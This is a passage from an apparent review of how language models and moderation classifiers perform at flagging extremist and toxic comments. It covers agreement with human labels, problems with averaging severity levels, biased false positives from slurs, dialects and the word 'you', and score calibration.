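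False positives were still rare as a share of all documents. GPT-4o mini confirmed 150 of the documents that Gemma 4 had flagged under the UK definition. If half of those were wrong, the false positive rate was about 75 in 200,000, or 0.04%. Precision was only around 50% because the base rate was so low. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about one document in 2,000 contains extremist narratives or hate speech. They call this a lower bound because they couldn't check how many such documents the models had missed.

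### How well do models match human labels?

In *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025) tested models on posts from India that people had labelled as one of three kinds of "extreme speech". Derogatory speech is uncivil or offensive, and can include protest against those in power. Exclusionary speech shuts out a group, often through humour. Dangerous speech could lead to physical harm. Extreme speech in this sense is much broader than extremism, and might well include the furious citizen's comment.

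They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The table shows the scores on 987 test posts. "Prompt only" means that the model got no training on the labelled posts.

| Model | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
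| GPT-4o mini, prompt only | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, after training | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, prompt only | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after training | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Random guessing would average about 0.33, so the small Llama model was close to chance at first. After training on about 3,200 labelled posts, it beat the far larger GPT-4o, which was given only a prompt. The labelled examples evidently taught the models something about how these annotators used the categories that the prompt had not. Exclusionary speech remained the hardest kind even after training, which fits with its reliance on jokes. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

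The dataset contains no harmless posts, so it can't be used to measure how often a model would mistake an ordinary comment for an extreme one, which is what a moderator would most want to know.

More recent studies compare models with people using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), two people labelled videos for problematic content, including extremism, with a kappa of only 0.44. Three language models scored between 0.41 and 0.44 against human labels, and Claude Sonnet 5 barely did better than the much older GPT-4o mini. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) studies a related subject, six forms of hostility between social groups. Two trained annotators had a kappa of 0.64 before they resolved their disagreements,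 and the best model reached 0.59 against the labels they agreed on.

By this standard, models are about as good as a second person. But two people agree so little that the standard is low, and a more capable model can't raise agreement much if the labels reflect unsettled definitions.

XGUARD has less evidence behind its grades. Llama 3, also one of the six models under test, assigned the levels using a prompt with a few examples. In a related task, where extremist outputs were sorted into types such as propaganda and recruitment, between 28% and 51% were sorted correctly, depending on which model had written them. Abishethvarman and colleagues report no accuracy figure for the levels.

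### Can levels be averaged?

Levels are useful because a yes-or-no label puts a slogan and a plan in the same category. Praising an attack and organising one call for different responses, from watching an account to phoning the police. In the XGUARD tests, Gemma produced extremist content for 97% of the prompts and DeepSeek for 83%. The grades show that their answers were concentrated at levels 2 and 3, sympathy and propaganda, which is still bad but a different problem from helping someone plan a bombing.

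Averaging the levels is a problem because their descriptions give an order but not the distances between them. In an average, every step has the same weight, so moving from harmless talk to vague suspicion counts for as much as moving from propaganda to planning an attack.

A discussion with ten comments voicing vague suspicion, all at level 1 on XGUARD's scale, averages 1. Another with eight harmless comments at level 0 and two at level 4 from people planning an attack averages 0.8, so the first discussion seems more extreme. Numbering the top level 10 instead of 4 would fit the level descriptions equally well and keep the levels in the same order, but the second discussion would then average 2 and seem more extreme.

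The EvoCorps evaluation has this problem. It gives the five classes scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, averages them over all the comments and multiplies by 100. The result can also be written as

average extremity = 25 × (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄),

where S₁ is the share of comments at level 1 or above, S₂ the share at level 2 or above, and so on. Each of the four boundaries gets the same weight.

By the end of the simulation, average extremity was 45.1 when malicious accounts operated unopposed and 31.1 when EvoCorps intervened. This 14-point drop could mean that 14 in every 100 comments went from "very extreme" to "very moderate", or that 56 in every 100 went from "neutral" to "moderate" while the extreme comments did not change. Lin and colleagues also computed the share of comments in each class, which could distinguish these cases, but their main results give only the averages.

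The scale's middle class makes the score even harder to interpret. A discussion of only "neutral" comments would score 50, which is more extreme than the score for the simulation with unopposed malicious accounts. EvoCorps could therefore lower the score by getting people to express mild opinions instead of none.

Lin and colleagues argue that biases in the grading are under control because every condition used the same model and prompt. This is a good answer to the worry that the grader is too harsh across the board, but it doesn't help with unequal steps between levels, because two conditions can differ at different points on the scale. Their check on the labels was also lenient. They compared each label with an earlier one and counted the two as agreeing if they were at most one level apart, so "neutral" agreed with "extreme". Two graders choosing levels at random would pass that test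 52% of the time.

Averages are sometimes a reliable way to compare discussions. If, for every level, one discussion has at least as large a share of comments at or above that level as another, its average will be at least as high under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. Publishing the share of comments at each level lets readers check whether this condition holds. XGUARD publishes something similar, an "attack severity curve" that shows how many answers fall at each level.

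A deeper problem is that models may not use the levels in order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. Nine of the questions had five possible answers, and some asked whether a comment was dehumanising or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing:

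log(probability of answer k ÷ probability of answer k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τₖ.

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a high answer to the question, α is how reluctant the rater is to give high answers, and τₖ is the threshold between answers k − 1 and k. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, but they should increase with k. If the threshold for answer 3 is lower than the one for answer 2, then answer 2 is never the most likely answer.

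The thresholds were in order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacks. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide they were in no clear order. Agreement between the models gave no warning of this, as Krippendorff's alpha for the violence question was a respectable 0.76. People had trouble as well. The researchers who built the dataset had already merged the five answers on genocide into two because human raters' thresholds didn't work properly either. (These answers express how far a rater agrees with a statement, while XGUARD's levels describe different kinds of behaviour, so the finding may not carry over completely. The severe end of a scale is still where one would most want the steps to work.)

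All nine models gave high answers more readily than the median human rater, but how much more readily varied by question. Compared with their own general tendency, they were more likely to apply the overall label "hate speech" and mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. That could matter for the EvoCorps analyst, whose top level covers both hate speech and incitement. A model might readily assign level 4 to an offensive comment but be less likely to assign it to a real threat phrased indirectly.

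One alternative is to use more than one scale. *Beyond Dataset Creation* (2024) introduces COUNTER, a dataset of radical content in English, French and Arabic, with separate labels for how radical a text is and whether it contains a call for action. The neighbour could then score fairly high on radicalism and low on calls for action, while the reverse could be true of the arsonist's message.

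## Which harmless comments get flagged?

A false positive rate is an average over all harmless comments, so some kinds may be flagged far more often than others. A system with a rate of 5% might flag 5% of every kind, or it might flag 23% of one kind that makes up a tenth of the total and 3% of everything else. The small average errors that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found when language models scored isolated sentences could also be concentrated in a few sentences. A model that over-rated one sentence in ten by 1.6 points and scored the rest perfectly would average 0.16 points above the human mean, the typical gap they found for toxicity.

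Recent audits suggest that the errors do cluster, sometimes around features as ordinary as the word "you".

### Words that often appear in abuse

If most of the training comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier will treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity and flag comments in which people describe themselves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that group names can become false signals in this way. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that the Twitter accounts of many prominent American drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a way of coping with hostility, and the software scored these insults as if they were sincere.

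HateCheck, a set of test sentences from the same year, included reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use with pride or affection, as in "We fought hard for queer rights." The four models in the original test classified only about 18% to 40% of these sentences correctly, though they got almost all of the harmless swearing right. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs.

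In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) checked whether commercial moderation services had fixed these problems. Between March and August 2024, they sent five services about five million queries, using four datasets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for two of the datasets: Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, and HateXplain, a collection of short posts for hate speech research.

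| Service | False positive rate, news comments | Miss rate, news comments | False positive rate, short posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 42% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 44% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% | 26% | 41% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% | 28% | 61% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% | 2% | 77% |

Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless news comments, even though the test included only news comments on which all the human raters agreed. Every service flagged at least two in five of the harmless short posts. The words that contributed most to these false alarms included "gay", "jews", "loser" and "coward".

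In a second experiment, the same team changed only the group that a sentence mentioned. Replacing a majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale of 0 to 1. The effect was much smaller for Black people and women, and mostly absent for Latinos. Such associations could come from the labels in HateXplain itself, where 85% of the sentences that mention a minority group in neutral terms are labeled "hate speech".

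Two of the researchers also read 928 of the false positives and sorted them by type. The shares differed a lot between services.

| Type of text | Share of a service's false positives |
|---|---|
| Descriptive statement | 9–35% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 6–27% |
| Slur, in a text that wasn't hateful | 5–23% |
| Counter-speech | 6–9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 0–10% |
| Dialect | 1–7% |
| Swearing | 2–6% |

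Counter-speech, which answers hateful speech, often repeats the hateful words. An invented example is "'Go back where you came from' is a disgusting thing to say to a nurse." A system that can't distinguish quoting from endorsing will flag both the original comment and the objection to it. Nikolaev and Mattheis had a similar problem with news reports about extremism.

These services were tested in 2024, and general language models seem to make the simplest errors much less often. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, had seven systems score hundreds of thousands of sentences that say something positive about a group. When the sentences contained no slurs, most systems gave them an average hate score below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1.

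Harmless comments can still get flagged when they contain reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit from November 2026, tested the guard model Llama Guard 3 on three slurs that people use both as insults and in reclaimed ways. The model flagged reclaimed uses of two of them at high rates. It also put reclaimed and insulting uses in the same category, hate, so moderators couldn't use the category to tell them apart.

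### Dialects and other languages

Early classifiers often mistook African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary, for abuse. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets, according to the review by Sabadin and colleagues. The human labels were part of the cause. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably written in.

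The bias hasn't disappeared from the classifiers people still use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular open model, and found that it scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. (An average score doesn't tell us how many harmless comments cross a threshold, which depends on where the site has set it.)

The evidence on general language models is more mixed. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used a small Llama model to rewrite 3,000 sentences in five dialects, then measured how often the verdicts of four models, including the same Llama model, changed. The rewrites changed 8% to 11% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and 20% to 23% of the older GPT-3.5's. Stating the speaker's ethnicity changed only about 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. Harmless sentences were more likely to be reclassified as "hateful" in African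 American or Jamaican dialect than in the others. But the two larger models rarely changed a harmless verdict, and British English caused more changes overall than African American English.

Some of those changes may have been correct, because the rewriting was crude. The "British" version of a sentence about wanting to shoot children was a wish for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", which is still nasty but much milder. All four models are also out of date.

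Systems are harder to judge in other languages, because few have good test data. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. They used sentences that share words but differ in purpose, such as an insult and a friendly remark with the same slur. They then compared each system's ability to rank the harmful sentences higher with the accuracy of a single native speaker. The systems fell short of the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but all five were close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

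A low false positive rate can be misleading. A system that works very poorly in a language may flag almost nothing written in it, so speakers of that language appear to be treated very fairly even though the system also misses the abuse they receive.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a trigger that is far more common than slurs or dialect. They used 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Crowd raters, usually four per comment, had read each one on its own, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of them called it toxic. By that standard, 7.6% were toxic. Yue and Vance compared these labels with those from seven language models and seven classifiers. They ran each classifier at two thresholds, its usual one and one that flagged as many comments as the raters did, for a total of 14 classifier settings.

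Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same question as the raters, with the same definitions. The table shows how often the models flagged harmless comments, grouped by how many times the comment contained "you" or a related form such as "your" or "yourself".

| | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
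| A single human rater | 6% | 10% |

The pattern held among comments of similar length, which matters because longer comments contain more "you"s and more opportunities to be rude. It also held among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, where Haiku's rate rose from 8% to 43%.

Part of the problem is that the two Claude models flag so many comments, 22% and 27% of the total. Yue and Vance therefore also set thresholds at which each language model flagged about as many comments as the raters had. All seven models still flagged harmless comments with four or more "you"s 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

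To test whether the word "you" was causing the flags, the researchers replaced "you" with "they", "your" with "their" and so on, and had the models score both versions. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". Among plainly harmless replies at least two levels down in a thread, the swap cut the share that Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%. Changing "they" to "you" in other plainly harmless replies raised the share from 10% to 15%. Rewriting the comments more naturally, instead of just swapping pronouns, gave similar results.

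The word "you" is only part of the explanation. Removing it from harmless comments that used it four or more times lowered Haiku's false positive rate by 12 points, but the rate was still far above the 12% for comments that never contained it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from things that go along with addressing someone, such as disagreement and pointed questions.

### Why deeper replies look more toxic

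This bias matters most when researchers use the scores to study whole discussions. Replies usually address the person they answer, so "you" becomes more common further down a thread. The word appears in 23% of harmless comments that start a thread and 61% of those at least six levels down.

Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments that didn't contain the word "you" and 29% of those that did. Deep replies contain "you" more often, so at these rates Haiku would flag 22% of harmless deep replies and 16% of harmless opening comments, even if people were equally polite in both.

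Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of depth in the raters' labels but rises by 0.93 points per level in Haiku's. Rewriting every "you" in a 5% sample of the data removed two thirds of this false rise, and comparing only comments with the same number of "you"s removed all of it.

Detoxify showed almost no trend. A researcher who replaces a classifier with Haiku could therefore wrongly conclude that discussions escalate, even though only the tool had changed. Haiku also reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs of news sites that human labels clearly ranked by share of toxic comments.

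The bias is weaker on Reddit, Wikipedia's discussion pages and the social network Gab. When the prompt asked about the same kind of abuse that the human raters had looked for, Haiku flagged harmless comments from these sites 3 to 8 percentage points more often if they contained "you". In conversations between people and chatbots, the word "you" made no difference overall. All the data were in English, and the Claude models were the only commercial language models in the study.

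### Why context didn't help

Showing the model the comment that a reply answers made Haiku worse. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, while Sonnet's hardly changed. An improvement seemed more likely, because Muminovic's models often went wrong for lack of context, and a model should be less likely to flag a comment for saying "you" when it is clear who is being addressed.

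People reacted differently to the extra context. A separate group of raters had seen the earlier comment for about 9,900 of the replies. They called 1.2% of these replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, and the share they called toxic did not rise with depth.

When shown both comments, the models also seem to respond to more than pronouns. When both comments addressed someone, Haiku flagged 36% of harmless first-level replies and 50% of those at least five levels deep. Removing "you" from both comments lowered these rates only to 30% and 41%. Perhaps the models treat the back-and-forth of an argument as itself a sign of toxicity.

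Better instructions didn't solve the problem either. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself increased the false rise, and so did letting it reason for longer. Adding eight human-labeled examples made Haiku agree slightly more with the raters overall but made the trend less accurate.

### Agreement can hide the bias

Researchers usually check a model against a few hundred human labels and report how well the two agree, for example as Cohen's kappa. This measures how many errors the model makes, but doesn't show which kinds of comments it mislabels.

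Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A model catches 80% of the toxic comments at each depth, but its false positive rate is 5% at depth 0 and rises by one percentage point per level. Its kappa is 0.58, which many researchers would accept. Yet the share of comments it flags rises by 0.9 percentage points per level, even though the true share of toxic comments is constant.

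In general,

measured trend = (recall − false positive rate) × true trend + trend in the errors.

If the errors are unrelated to depth, the last term is zero on average. The measured trend is then too small but has the right sign, as long as recall is higher than the false positive rate. Haiku caught about 65% of toxic comments and flagged about 19% of harmless ones, so errors unrelated to depth would have shrunk the raters' trend from −0.12 to about −0.06. Haiku's measured trend was +0.93, and the difference came from errors that varied with depth, mostly false positives.

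The formula also shows why a standard correction backfires. Dividing the measured trend by (recall − false positive rate) undoes the shrinkage but magnifies the trend in the errors, which would turn Haiku's +0.93 into +2.02. Matching the overall number of flags, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for Wikipedia, is better but doesn't remove the exaggeration here. A version of Haiku that scored comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the raters did still exaggerated the trend by 0.39 points per level.

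A model can agree closely with the raters and still get the trend wrong. Yue and Vance prove that a model with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many comments as the raters, could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level on these data. That is the worst case, and in practice higher agreement usually went with smaller distortions. The best language model reached a kappa of only 0.33, below the 0.43 of a single human rater, so a routine agreement check would have given some warning. But it would have been a poor guide to which model to use, because with the number of flags matched, the two Claude models agreed best with the raters and distorted the trend most.

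### A thousand labels in the right places

Yue and Vance's solution is to use the model as a guide and let human labels determine the result. Their audit method, Threadsafe, works like this:

1. The language model and some cheap classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a small pilot sample.
3. A statistical model uses those labels to predict how likely people are to call each remaining comment toxic.
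4. People label more comments in four rounds, and the predictions improve after each one. A comment is more likely to be picked if it has a large influence on the trend and its label is hard to predict.
5. The final estimate adds up the predictions for all comments and corrects them with the human labels.

For the comments in the four rounds, the estimate is

sum of w × p over all comments + sum of w × (z − p) ÷ π over the labelled ones.

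Here w is a comment's influence on the trend, p is its predicted probability of being toxic, z is the human label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and π is the probability that the method picked it. To measure a trend with depth, comments far from the average depth get the most weight. (The pilot labels go into the total directly.)

Dividing each prediction error by π, the comment's chance of being picked, keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose a comment had a 1 in 50 chance of being picked, its predicted probability of being toxic was 0.1, and people called it toxic. The prediction was too low by 0.9, and the formula counts that error 50 times because the comment represents many similar ones that nobody checked. On average, these corrections exactly cancel the errors in the predictions, however biased the language model is, though a bad model makes the estimate less precise.

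With 250 labels, the typical margin of error for the trend was 1.34 points per level, too wide to rule out Haiku's result. With 1,000 labels it was 0.54, narrow enough to do so. Even with 8,000 labels, the margin of 0.16 is too wide to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend.

These audits were simulations on comments that already had human labels. About 95% of the time, the 95% intervals contained the value that labelling every comment would give. That value comes from human labels, so if the raters are biased against a dialect, Threadsafe will reproduce their bias.

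### Comments that sound like an argument

An earlier study also found many false positives without any obviously offensive words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o 30,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments. It flagged 49% of those that contained an offensive word and under 6% of the others. But the others were so much more numerous that they made up 70% of all the false positives. (Across all three of the study's datasets, the share was a little under half.)

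When asked why they had flagged a comment, the models gave only vague, formulaic answers. So Wang and colleagues instead asked who had most likely written the comment, and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described someone in a heated online debate. The researchers collected thousands of such scenarios for short comments that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B had wrongly flagged, and for comments the models had correctly passed.

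A program then measured how closely each comment and its scenario were related to a list of topics. If the scenario was closer to politics than the comment was, the model had added politics itself. For each topic, the researchers calculated

amplification = share of scenarios closer to the topic − share further from it

and subtracted the figure for correctly passed comments from the figure for false positives. Debate, conspiracy theories and politics stood out. Race made little difference. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer false positives than the other two models, but its errors were more strongly linked to these topics.

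Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the imagined scenarios don't prove that politics caused the errors, and they tested this more directly by adding introductions to 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 0.60% of the comments with a neutral introduction and 0.86% with "In a discussion about politics, a politician commented". The rate rose from 0.98% to 1.88% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 5.6% to 6.2% for Llama. Calling the speaker a Republican raised the rate more than calling them a Democrat in all three models.

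These effects are real but small. For GPT-4 Turbo, the difference is 13 comments in 5,000. The introduction changes both the topic and the speaker, so it's unclear which matters. Several of the false positives printed in the study, such as "Can you read?" and "Yes you are", contain "you", the word that Yue and Vance later identified. Some of the apparent link to debates may come from the models reacting to comments that address someone.

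### Same comment, different verdict

Systems also differ in which harmless comments they flag. Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases, and gave them to seven systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. For hateful sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.94 for Mistral's.

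Part of this comes from differences in scale. Judging by their output, OpenAI's service starts flagging at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so the same score means different things. Perspective's score measures toxicity, not hate speech. But some gaps are too large for scale to explain. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about "alt-right members" an average of 0.96, while GPT-4o gave them 0. For positive sentences containing slurs for Black people, such as "All [slur] are great people", Claude's averages were between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service had averages between 0.02 and 0.14.

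The general models also turned scores into decisions inconsistently. Claude and GPT-4o labeled a sentence hateful at a lower score for some groups than for others. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites earlier research that found similar disagreement, and concludes that language models don't apply a single, stable definition of hate speech.

The sentences in this experiment are artificial, and few people write "All white nationalists are wonderful". But the results suggest that Mistral's service reacts mainly to which group is mentioned, and OpenAI's to how the sentence describes that group.

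### Mistakes and disputes

Some false positives are plain mistakes, such as flagging a comment that recommends an awesome article. Swapping a word that shouldn't matter is a good way to find such mistakes, because the verdict should stay the same under any definition of toxicity.

Other false positives reflect disagreement about what counts as hateful. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues read the commercial services' false positives and thought that between 2% and 13% of them, depending on the service, were hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%, sometimes because they needed more context. For OpenAI and Perspective, nearly a quarter of the supposed errors fell into one of these two groups.

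The study of "you" has the same problem. Haiku called some comments toxic that no rater did, including "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Many moderators would agree with Haiku. Replacing "you" with "they" may also make such a comment actually less toxic, since it no longer insults someone in the conversation, who might leave because of it. Yue and Vance didn't have people rate the edited comments, so some of the changes in Haiku's verdicts could be justified.

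Haiku may be right about the lead paint, but this doesn't support its trend across reply depth. If most raters had missed real toxicity in deep replies, at least a minority would probably have noticed it. But toxicity fell with depth whether a comment needed 30% or 80% of the votes to count as toxic.

When a compliment contains a slur, whether Claude's high score is a false positive depends on the platform's rules. A platform that bans the word outright will count the score as correct, but one that allows reclaimed uses won't, so a more accurate model can't settle the disagreement.

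## Can a score be read as a probability?

A toxicity score can be read as a probability if it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of the comments that score 0.9 turn out to be toxic. A site with calibrated scores could predict how many of its flags would be wrong and send the doubtful comments to a person. Few moderation scores are calibrated when they come out of the model, and some don't measure the chance that a comment is toxic at all.

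### Severity, stated confidence and token probability

A severity rating measures how bad a comment is. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, for example, rates text for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm on a scale that can run from 0 to 7. The football fan's score of 2 on a scale of 1 to 7 is also a severity rating. Rescaling it to 0.17 doesn't make it a 17% chance of toxicity, because a comment that is definitely rude, but only mildly, can get a low score.

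Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. A token probability is the probability the model assigns to an answer before writing it. Suppose a model gives "toxic" a probability of 60% and "harmless" 20%, with the rest spread over other words. Programs usually ignore the other words and divide 60 by 80, which gives "toxic" 75%. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the same model's stated confidence can be well calibrated while its token probabilities are badly calibrated, or the reverse.

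Stated confidence tends to take only a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, used the open model Qwen3-32B to judge the sentiment of film reviews. Its answers had only eight different confidence levels, and more than half were at exactly 95%, which left very few places to put a threshold. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the reviews gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, but reaching 98% meant setting aside 39.7%, because there was no level in between. Averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probability, reduced that 39.7% to 28.1%. But this method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

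OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its moderation scores now "more accurately represent the probability" that a text breaks the rules. Its current guide, *Moderation*, instead calls the scores the model's confidence and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the model changes. Neither document reports how well calibrated the scores are.

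### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model judges 100 comments with 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right. Its confidence is too high by 0.20. Suppose it judges another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, so that the gap is zero. The average gap over all 200 comments is 0.10. This is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of comments in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|).

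Researchers usually form the groups by cutting the confidence scale into ten equal parts. Confidence here means confidence in the chosen label, whether toxic or harmless. A comment with a 3% chance of being toxic is labelled harmless with 97% confidence, so confidence in a yes-or-no decision never falls below 50%.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. If half of the comments are toxic, a program that tosses a coin and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

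### Two models that fail in opposite ways

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test, with about 200 items from each and roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. The models had to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it through, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Hu also recorded the token probabilities of A and B.

Most of the items aren't comments. Four of the benchmarks consist of requests to chatbots, sometimes with the replies, and another describes actions that are right or wrong. Only ToxiChat, which draws on Reddit, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, resemble a comment section.

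Hu tested six general models, four guard models and three reference models for comparison. Most are small open models, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Hu's check on the labels suggests how large the difference is. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 of the items and agreed with the benchmark labels with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. The best of the six general models was right on 86% of the items, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73. (The two larger models had the advantage of seeing each benchmark's policy.)

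The table shows the six general models. Both calibration columns give the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
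| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a statement from someone who found coming out to their parents hard but freeing. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The reference models were more balanced. GPT-5.4-mini had a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 19%, and GPT-4.1-mini had rates of 6% and 25%. A version of Llama trained to reason before answering had rates of 17% and 21%, so a model of that size doesn't have to flag most harmless items.

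Some of the difference between Llama and OLMo seems to come from the answer letters. When Hu swapped them on three of the benchmarks, so that (B) meant "flag", Llama's average false positive rate fell from 88% to 37%. OLMo's rose from 6% to 36%, while its miss rate fell from 43% to 12%. Llama apparently tends to answer A and OLMo B, whatever the letters mean. Rewording the instructions usually didn't change the direction of the errors, but a developer who wants to know whether a model flags too much should still test both letter assignments.

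All six general models were overconfident. Llama was right on 54% of the items, but its average confidence was far higher. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. OLMo showed the opposite pattern, with errors of 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on harmless ones. These differences are not visible in a single figure for the whole test. Llama's overall error was 0.37, but it would be much higher on a site where nearly all comments are harmless.

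Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model. Merdjanovska and colleagues got the same result for Qwen3-32B, with an average error over four datasets of 0.24 for stated confidence and 0.28 for token probability. This result may not hold everywhere, since *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure does better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even for the same answers.

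### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce if a developer has labelled examples. The standard method, temperature scaling, pulls every probability towards 0.5 by an amount that depends on a single number, the temperature T. (It uses the same mathematics as the temperature setting that controls randomness, but here the developer applies it to the score.) For a yes-or-no decision,

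new odds = (old odds)^(1/T), where odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability).

A token probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. At OLMo's best temperature of 2.7, the odds fall to 99^(1/2.7), or about 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.846. Llama's best temperature was 9.0, which lowers the odds to 1.67 to 1 and the probability to 0.625. Both models still flag the comment, because a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5 after scaling.

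Other thresholds have to change when the scores are scaled. If a site kept a threshold of 0.8 after scaling Llama's probabilities, it would flag a comment only if the original probability was at least 0.999996.

Hu chose each temperature on half of the items, by minimising a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes, and measured calibration on the other half. Over 20 random splits, the calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral's fell from 0.198 to 0.035 and Llama's from 0.368 to 0.118. Scaling didn't make either model more accurate. Llama's decisions were barely more accurate than chance, and scaling brought its confidence much closer to its accuracy.

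### Are guard models better?

Hu gave the guard models the same items, except for the benchmark on right and wrong actions, which falls outside what they are for.

| Model | False positive rate | Miss rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 33% | 18% | 0.21 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% | 0.16 |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% | 0.09 |
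| Aegis | 19% | 17% | 0.08 |

Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Aegis all had fewer false positives and better calibration than the general models' average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma also had many more misses. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses were harms it wasn't built to detect. WildGuard and Aegis did better on both kinds of error, but each had trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

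The general models' average is also a weak baseline, partly because including Llama raises its false positive rate from 23% to 33%. Qwen2.5-32B alone had a false positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 9% on these six benchmarks, close to WildGuard's performance.

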